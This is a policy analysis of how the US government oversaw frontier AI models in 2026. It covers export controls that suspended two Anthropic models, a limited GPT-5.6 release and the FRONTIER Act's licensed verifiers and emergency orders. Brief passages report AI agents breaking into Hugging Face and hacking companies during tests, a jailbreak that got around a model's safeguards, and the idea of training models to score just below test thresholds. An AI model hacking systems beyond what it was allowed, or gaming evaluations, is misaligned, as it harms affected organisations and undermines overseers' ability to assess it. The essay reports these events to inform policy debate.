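On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI under his general authority as president, not under any AI statute. The order's stated reason was that advanced AI creates new national security problems, and most of it deals with cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

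The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it, so Halden could not go to court if the government took sixty days instead of thirty. The thirty-day limit covers only the period before release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how much longer the public might wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that developers could decline to take part and leave the government unable to examine their models.

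### The export control order

Ten days later, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to a limited group of users.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the department threatened to prosecute the company. Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg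 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the license requirement the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a Commerce Department regulation, lets officials privately tell a company that it needs a license because an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

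The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

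On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos again, while Fable stayed blocked. Restoring Mythos first, though it was the less protected model, makes sense if officials trusted carefully chosen users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards. Officials lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, nineteen days after shutting it off. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

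### Whether using a model is an export

People who use Fable send it questions over the internet and get answers, but never see its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely like this was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department did not already have that power.

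The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department could defend itself by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign company would ask Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Distillation might eventually give away much of the technology. But a skilled engineer can also work back from the machine-readable version of a program to its source code, and the department's rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

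On the second legal ground, Mayer Brown thought there was public evidence for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner in the world. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

### The five questions applied to the order

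1. Who wrote the standard? Nobody had published one that Anthropic could have followed before June 12. When Lutnick eased the order, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners, according to Tech Policy Press.
2. Who judged compliance? Lutnick did. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the letter needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that assesses models.
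3. What could the order block? On paper it covered only foreign nationals, but in practice every customer lost access to the models. Anthropic's American staff could still use them, and the company could go on training new ones.
4. How long did it last? It lasted eighteen days, until Lutnick decided to end it. De Mooy points out that the customers who depended on these models had no defined path to getting them back.
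5. Who could overturn it? A court might have, although the export control statute limits ordinary judicial review. Legion's lawsuit was only a week old when Lutnick lifted the controls. Members of Congress raised concerns in a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), but a letter could not lift the order.

Lutnick therefore had almost as much freedom as the secretary who can refuse H4. The main difference is that Lutnick had to find some connection with foreigners.

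### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under a softer restriction. It had shown the model to officials and, at their request, limited the initial release to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. The limited release lasted two weeks. Officials issued no order and cited no statute, so OpenAI could legally have refused. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process under the June executive order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable.

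This restriction was milder than the one on Fable but harder to challenge. Halden could at least show a judge a letter from the secretary. If it had instead agreed to a request over the phone, it would first have had to prove that the official had threatened it.

The government was supposed to finish the framework for these reviews by August 1. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 27 the White House had shared a draft with developers for comment but had not published it. In early August, De Mooy wrote that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The executive order provides some basis for this because it makes the tests classified. Foreign governments could learn from published tests which abilities worry the NSA, and developers might train their models to score just below the limit. But the order does not require the rest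 of the framework to be secret, and publishing the length of a review or the way to appeal against it would reveal little to foreign governments.

### The government's security case

The danger from Fable was plausible. It was the same model as Mythos, so only its safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking abilities, which reportedly included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly, and relied on monitoring to catch attackers quickly when that happened.

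An official who hears of a possible jailbreak may not know how serious it is. If the report is right, foreign intelligence services could be using the model against hospitals and power companies within a day. Restricting the model over a false report would lose a rich company some revenue and leave its customers with an older model for a while. Because the possible losses are so unequal, it is reasonable to act before the report is confirmed. There is also good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works, since others could copy it.

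Kessler denied that the department had acted on a phone call from a business leader and said it had relied on its own evaluation of the risk. More evidence that such models could do real damage appeared in July. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying society might need a way to buy time. The break-ins made the government's concern more credible, but they happened during testing, so a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented them.

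Several critics accept much of this case. De Mooy thinks it reasonable for the government to review frontier models before release. Ball calls the security concerns legitimate, and Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. They object mainly to how the administration used its power. Urgency justified an unexplained order on June 12, but it was a weaker excuse two weeks later, when officials had had time to write down their reasons.

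### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

When Trump signed the June order, Ball predicted that its voluntary testing would become compulsory licensing. In Hyperdimensional later that month, he argued that the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He wrote that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, not even the administration, which had no standard for deciding when a powerful model was safe enough. Without one, he argued, officials would always find it easier to refuse.

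Ball also doubted that the administration had the expertise to write a good standard quickly. The administration had hired a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee to run CAISI, then fired him within days. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Another director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

According to Ball, delay is expensive because developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. Delay also keeps the best models in the hands of the government and a few large companies. Howard feared in 2023 that licensing would have this effect, and in 2026 it happened for a few weeks without a licensing law. OpenAI, Ball's future employer, had an interest in faster releases.

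His prediction that officials would keep saying no was too pessimistic, since both Fable and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks. But Kessler's testimony supports his main argument. When a congressman asked whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Developers have little choice about testing if refusing means risking an export ban.

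Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memorandum about Anthropic, warned that export controls would probably return for companies that do not "cooperate." The Cato Institute objects that there is no published threshold for how much cooperation is enough.

### De Mooy's tests for a fair process

De Mooy proposed five questions that any review process should be able to answer:

| Question | De Mooy's standard | Practice in the summer of 2026 |
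|---|---|---|
| Which models need review? | Published categories of dangerous ability, and a public account of how the NSA director decides | Classified tests and no public threshold |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a legal power | Up to thirty days, with no rule on when they start or what happens afterwards |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 organizations, chosen without published criteria |
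| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | A letter without details for Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction and its basis | A secret framework, and reported instructions to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments |

The government has done something similar with encryption. For decades, its export rules stated what strength of encryption required a license, while it kept its methods of assessing products secret. De Mooy would also limit officials to five options: let a release proceed, attach conditions, limit it to certain users, delay it for a fixed time to collect evidence, or restrict it under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision.

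Automatic release at the deadline is the most debatable part. It would protect Halden from a secretary who never answers, but would also allow the release of a dangerous model if an understaffed agency ran out of time. The exception for a defined legal power helps only if such a power exists and covers the danger. The export control law is a poor fit for a model that Americans could misuse as easily as foreigners could.

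### Evidence of retaliation and its limits

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is good evidence that officials will use a security power against a critic. Lin had the officials' public statements, their emails and the memorandum. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in her case, though it upheld the exclusion under the other statute. No comparable evidence exists about the export control order. The order affected the same company fifteen weeks later, which looks suspicious, but officials also slowed down OpenAI, and the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Because the government never published its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it issued the order out of caution or spite.

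Congress cannot prevent such restrictions just by declining to pass a licensing law, because officials can stretch older laws that do not mention frontier AI. It is less clear that a dedicated law would have worked better, because the supply chain statute already required the department to consider less intrusive measures, and the department did not do so properly. Two companies' experience under one administration is too little evidence to establish how often officials would abuse such powers. It is also unclear whether the restrictions prevented an attack, since nobody knows what foreign users would have done with Fable in those nineteen days.

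The dates suggest that a lawsuit would not have ended the export control order any sooner. Lin issued her injunction seventeen days after Anthropic sued, then delayed its effect for a week so the government could appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. If another judge had followed the same timetable, the export control order would have ended before an injunction took effect, even if Anthropic had sued the day the order arrived.

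## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026: licensed verifiers and expiring emergency orders

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced a bill that would set a procedure for such shutdowns. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make the largest developers hire private verifiers licensed by the government. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model in an emergency, through orders that expire.

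The bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered teacher training, cybersecurity and labor statistics. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so they split it up. The frontier provisions became H.R. 9925 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

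The June draft had no emergency orders because its sponsors wrote it before the government restricted Fable. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued soon afterwards that even if the restriction was justified, the government should not have had to improvise it from laws meant for other things, with no due process for the company. The July bill contains a detailed procedure for emergency orders. It also drops the June draft's three-year expiry date, so the power to issue these orders would have no end date, although each order would still expire.

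### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by how much computation they use and how much they earn and spend. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
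| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

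Suppose Halden has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over three years, which puts it in the top tier. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. If Halden ignored its own framework for a month, it could owe $30 million.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) reports cosponsor Rep. Scott Franklin's argument that tying coverage to spending spares smaller companies needless paperwork. But a company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier, even if it used a very dangerous model internally every day.

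A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, and so could not widen the law's reach without a vote in Congress. This would also prevent the official from extending the law to cheaper models that have dangerous capabilities, a problem that will probably grow as training gets more efficient.

The under secretary would have much more freedom over frameworks. Under the state laws, Halden can set its limit on the pathogen test at 50 percent. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, after public comment, and review them every year. Those requirements could rule out a limit of 50 percent. They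 could also become very demanding, because the bill lists the subjects they must cover but lets the under secretary decide how strict they are.

### Licensing, access and reports

To become an independent verification organization (IVO), an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with the technology. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions. An IVO could hire specialists for part of the work, such as tests for biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the result.

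Halden would have to give its IVO the records, staff, systems and unredacted documents it reasonably needs, and could impose only narrow security rules. The assessment would cover both H4, which is on the market, and H5, which is in the laboratory. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and could choose to report more often. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

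Suppose the IVO concludes that Halden does too little to detect hackers who use H4. It sends its report to Halden and the under secretary at the same time, so Halden has no formal opportunity to soften it before the government sees it. Halden has fourteen days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within thirty days of receiving the report, Halden must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates an earlier favorable finding, it has seven days to report that too.

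Halden might still do nothing about the hackers. Bullock saw this problem in the June draft, which penalized developers for failing to hire a verifier or give it access, but did not clearly penalize them for ignoring its advice. The July bill is only a little better. It requires Halden to answer the report, and requires the under secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A rule that forced Halden to follow the IVO's advice might not survive in court, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

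Halden would choose and pay its IVO, which creates the conflict of interest that Weil criticizes. The bill leaves most of the protection against this conflict to regulations, but its rules for revoking licenses also discourage IVOs from being lenient. If a model that an IVO verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the under secretary must revoke the IVO's license unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. A cautious IVO would therefore have a reason to report every fault it could think of. This could make its reports stricter, but it could also make them longer without making them stricter.

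Lawsuits would put almost no additional pressure on the IVO. If H4 contributed to a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for property damage. Suits over death or serious injury would require clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed it. Few organizations would want to assess frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them, so some protection is probably necessary. But this protection would cover even a grossly negligent IVO. Unlike Ball's 2025 proposal, which offered legal protection to developers, this bill protects only verifiers, so the hospital that H4 shut down could still sue Halden.

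### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would have to decide whether Halden achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Gary Marcus had suggested a similar test to the Senate in 2023. Put as simply as possible, H4 would pass if

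*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *L* is the harm it would do. Suppose three honest verifiers all think a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The other numbers are also invented.

| Verifier | Expected benefit of H4 | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | Acceptable |
| B | $5 billion | 1% | $10 billion | Unacceptable |
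| C | $50 billion | 1% | $10 billion | Acceptable |

No existing data could show which of them is right. Nobody can run a trial to see how often H4 causes a catastrophe, the way drug regulators can run trials on thousands of patients. The bill also does not specify how to count benefits. If customers already have a model nearly as good as H4, a verifier could credit H4 with everything people use it for or only with its small improvement over that model. Halden would presumably look for a verifier that credited it with everything.

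The test has another weakness, which better data would not fix. A model passes if its benefits exceed its risk, so the test permits more danger in a more useful model and does not require a safeguard even if it costs little. If verifier A is right, Halden could remove a filter, let the chance of catastrophe rise from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and still pass.

A broad test at least covers H4's hacking skill, which a fixed limit on the pathogen score would miss. Applying the test takes judgment, but the bill gives most of that judgment to a private body instead of the secretary who dislikes Halden's chief executive.

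The government would keep some discretion, because the under secretary applies the same vague test when granting and revoking licenses. An under secretary with a grudge could decide that H4's risks outweigh its benefits and revoke the license of the IVO that had approved it. Halden would then need another IVO and might owe fines until it found one, but it could keep selling H4. Only an emergency order could take a model off the market, not a revoked license or a bad report from an IVO.

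### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, but the secretary could also act without a referral. An order could apply to everyone or only to certain users, purposes or means of access. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

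The procedure has six stages:

1. **Preliminary determination.** The secretary decides provisionally that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This does not require a technical assessment. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can overrule the advice.
2. **Notice.** The developer gets a warning and an opportunity to fix the problem and respond. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing and give the developer an opportunity to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
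3. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the danger. Four congressional committees get a copy within three days.
4. **Hearing.** The developer can request one within ten days. The secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, and must decide within thirty days of the request.
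5. **Final order.** The secretary makes a written finding with facts and reasons, and publishes the order with any necessary redactions. It lasts ninety days.
6. **Renewal or rescission.** The secretary can renew the order for up to ninety days at a time, as often as necessary, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time. The secretary must lift the order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within fourteen days.

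If Halden received an order about H4 and waited as long as possible to request a hearing, the latest dates would be these:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halden receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| 10 | Halden requests a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary decides |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if there is no final order |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses if the secretary does not renew it |

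Halden would do better to request the hearing immediately. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the secretary's decision, so if Halden made the request on day 1, the secretary would decide by day 31 and the provisional order would end by day 38. If Halden didn't request a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order as soon as the ten days ended.

The defaults favor the developer. If the secretary never held the hearing, the provisional order would expire on day 45 and the secretary could not issue a final one. The secretary has to keep acting and explaining to keep H4 off the market, while under a licensing law simply not answering would be enough. The government also bears the burden of proof, which avoids one of the constitutional problems with licensing but gives up the advantage of having the company that knows the model best prove that it is safe.

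The hearing has limited independence because the secretary who issued the order also decides whether the evidence supports it, and can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing. The bill's right to see the evidence has no exception for classified information, but officials would probably resist handing over intelligence reports. The bill provides no way to resolve that dispute, such as clearances for Halden's lawyers.

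The requirement for a technical assessment is even weaker. It applies to final orders only if the secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, and section 8 does not require the secretary to publish any. A secretary who wanted to avoid an assessment could keep the methods secret, as the administration has done with its tests of hacking ability.

The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, which requires only a foreseeable and material risk. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is years away. Even if a verifier concluded that H4's benefits outweigh its risk, the secretary could suspend it, because section 8 does not require anyone to consider benefits.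 A judge might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Halden would first have to get its case to court.

### Forty-five days without a court

Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would have to set a schedule within ten days and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise illegal. But no court could review a provisional order on those grounds until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a court might never review it.

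A nineteen-day shutdown like Fable's could therefore end without any review. Even the secretary's own hearing might come too late. If Anthropic had received a provisional order on June 12 and requested a hearing that evening, the secretary could have waited until July 12 to decide, eleven days after Fable was back on the market.

The company would still have been better off than it was in June. It would have had a description of the danger and a list of conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have had a copy by June 15. The secretary could not have issued a second provisional order against the same use of the model without materially different facts, but each new model might provide them. Because the first few months of sales matter, a secretary could do serious damage with one unreviewed order per release.

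The bill lets courts hear constitutional claims at any time, but this exception may not cover the most likely abuse. It applies to claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Halden would instead claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish its chief executive for television interviews. Anthropic won its case against the Pentagon in California with that kind of argument. Judges are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so Halden might get a hearing, but it would probably have to spend part of the forty-five days arguing about whether the court could hear its claim.

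There is a reasonable case for making developers wait for court review. A judge could lift an order before anyone understood the danger, and if Halden then published H4's weights, the mistake would be permanent. But forty-five days is a long wait. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, it normally expires after fourteen days. Congress could let courts review a provisional order after a similar period and still leave officials time to investigate a jailbreak.

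### Restrictions on other legal grounds

The bill would make section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it referred expressly to section 8. This is the bill's most direct response to the events of early 2026, when officials relied on laws that did not mention frontier AI.

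But the clause covers only actions that officials take "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably not have prevented most of what happened:

| Action in 2026 | Reason officials gave | Would the clause have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Distrust of a supplier that limits how the military may use its model | Almost certainly not |
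| The export control order on Fable and Mythos | Foreign access to a technology important to national security | Possibly, if Anthropic could show that officials mainly feared catastrophic cyberattacks |
| The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | A voluntary review before wider release | Possibly, but there was no order for a court to declare unenforceable |

The export control order is the hardest case. A large enough cyberattack counts as a catastrophe under the bill, so Anthropic could have argued that fear of hacking was the real reason for the order. But it would have had to prove this from a letter that gave no details, and the government could have answered that it was worried about China's access to American technology.

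An official who justified an order by citing an impending catastrophe would have to give reasons and hold a hearing, and the order would expire. The official might avoid these limits by instead citing foreign access or the company's unreliability as a supplier. Congress could close this gap by applying the clause to any order that suspends a frontier model's general availability, whatever the reason, and then listing exceptions. The exceptions would be difficult to write because the government needs to be able to choose its own suppliers and keep some technology from hostile armies.

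The clause also conflicts with the rule on court review. The clause lets a developer sue over any restriction on these grounds that is "not taken in accordance with" section 8. If the secretary skipped the warning to Halden and failed to explain why, Halden could argue that the provisional order was such a restriction and that a court could hear the case at once. The government would reply that no court may review a provisional order before a final order is issued. The bill doesn't make clear which provision would prevail.

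### An office without a budget

The under secretary would carry out most of the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the position is created by a single line in the bill's definitions. The secretary of commerce would fill it without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The secretary, who would decide on emergency orders, would therefore also choose the person who licenses the verifiers.

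The June draft gave these tasks to CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing office for assessing models. It authorized $100 million a year for three years and allowed CAISI to pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The July bill does not mention CAISI and authorizes no funding or special hiring. Its only fees cover developer registration. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and model changes, and would spend part of that time finding an under secretary and staff.

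A weak office would endanger verification, because developers would not need an IVO until one year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. An under secretary who opposed the law could keep verification from starting by licensing nobody. A conscientious one might also license nobody, because it may be impossible to find honestly that every element of a plan is adequate to ensure that frontier models are acceptably safe. Fathom had expected few organizations to qualify even under California's SB 813.

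The first license could also cause trouble, because it would start the compliance deadline for every very large developer even if that IVO had room for only one client. If five developers then competed for that one place, four would break the law through no fault of their own. The verifier could charge almost anything, and the under secretary would hesitate to revoke the only license in the country. In response, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out. Congress would learn of a shortage from these reports, but they would not fix it.

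### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state legislators feared losing the power to limit AI's worst effects. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" and objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

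Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would accept preemption only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without one would amount to a moratorium on regulation. She thought a single standard made sense for building models, with states keeping control over how people use them. Her cosponsors add that developers should not have to follow fifty different laws.

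Bullock gave a more practical argument for a federal law. Illinois requires audits, but its statute gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, so auditors may compete by being less demanding. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complicated regulations. Bullock nevertheless thought the June draft would do more harm than good, because nobody knew how courts would read "specifically regulating". Bullock said that replacing only the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal versions would be "a very reasonable compromise".

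The July bill comes close to that compromise. It preempts state requirements for developers in those three areas, as far as they concern catastrophic risk, but not laws on children's safety, state purchasing and the use of AI. California's planned system of licensed verifiers would conflict with it. The state's proposed emergency shutdowns might not, because shutdown orders are not among the three areas and the exclusivity clause restrains only federal officials. If the bill and the shutdown proposal both became law, the governor could stop H4 in California even if the secretary refused to or the secretary's order had expired.

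The narrower preemption, however, would be permanent. In June, Trahan had described the three-year limit as a "forcing function" that would make Congress return to the subject and check whether the law was working. Without that limit, supporters of state laws would need a new act of Congress to restore them.

The bill's wording also leaves unclear which state laws it preempts. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might decide that California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is not new. The sponsors intend the clause to cover SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists it as a target, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

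On the sponsors' reading, neither state nor federal rules would apply for a time. The preemption clause would take effect immediately, but Halden would have a year before federal law required it to have a framework. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, California could stop enforcing its framework requirement a year before the federal one began. Assessments by IVOs would start later still, or never if the under secretary licensed no IVOs. A clause that kept each state duty in force until its federal replacement began would solve this problem fairly easily.

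States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for penalties, which offers some protection against an administration that ignores violations by a favored company. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement might end it.

### Powers short of a shutdown

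Fathom welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification, but wanted it to give the government tools to act "upstream", by pushing companies to close known gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

Fathom is right about the gap. If the IVO reports that Halden cannot detect hackers who use H4, the under secretary can order another assessment, and the public can read a redacted summary. The next step up is an emergency order, with penalties of $10 million a day and prison for anyone who willfully violates it. An official who thinks H4 is getting dangerous must either wait or call the danger imminent, and the loose definition of "imminent" makes the second option tempting.

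Milder powers could make shutdowns rarer, but officials would use these powers more often and on weaker evidence. The test of whether a model's risks outweigh its benefits would also be a poor guide, because a determined official could find that almost any model fails it. Congress could limit this abuse by letting the under secretary enforce only fixes that an IVO had already recommended in writing, with a deadline and a right of appeal. Halden would then have to deal with the hackers, but an official who disliked its chief executive could not invent a new demand. A public agency would also make the final decision, as the courts require when a private body helps to regulate an industry.

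## An industry-funded regulator and a voluntary accord, June to December 2026

American stockbrokers already pay for a private regulator that works under a public agency. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for frontier AI, and the White House was soon considering its own plan. But by the end of September, President Trump and six companies had settled for a one-page accord that relies on the companies to police themselves.

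### How brokers fund and run FINRA

FINRA, which tried to expel the broker Alpine, is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that the SEC supervises. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses brokers' staff and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

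FINRA takes no taxpayer money. Barnes reports in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* that it collected $1.4 billion in 2025 and returned $100 million of that year's fees to its members. Fines came to $74.2 million that year, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and the board may spend them only on particular purposes, such as educating investors. FINRA therefore has little financial reason to invent violations. The fees are a more likely source of bias, because the board that sets them includes people from the firms that pay them.

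That board has 22 seats, of which 10 go to the industry, 11 to the public and one to FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot fill them all. The board appoints the other governors, including every public one. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors, but the public governors hold only half the seats and need one more vote for a majority.

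Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but past relationships are allowed. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complains in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors join after long careers in the securities industry and that advocates for investors rarely get a seat on the board.

The SEC also supervises how FINRA is organized. In March 2009, FINRA asked to change the makeup of its regulatory subsidiary's board. The SEC published the proposal for comment and approved it eight weeks later in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009). An official with a grudge against a broker would have to either persuade FINRA to act or overrule it in public.

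### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that the AI industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. This test could catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach the 10^26 threshold, but it would also let the body decide whom it regulates. The body could lower its thresholds at any update, whereas the under secretary could only raise those in the FRONTIER Act.

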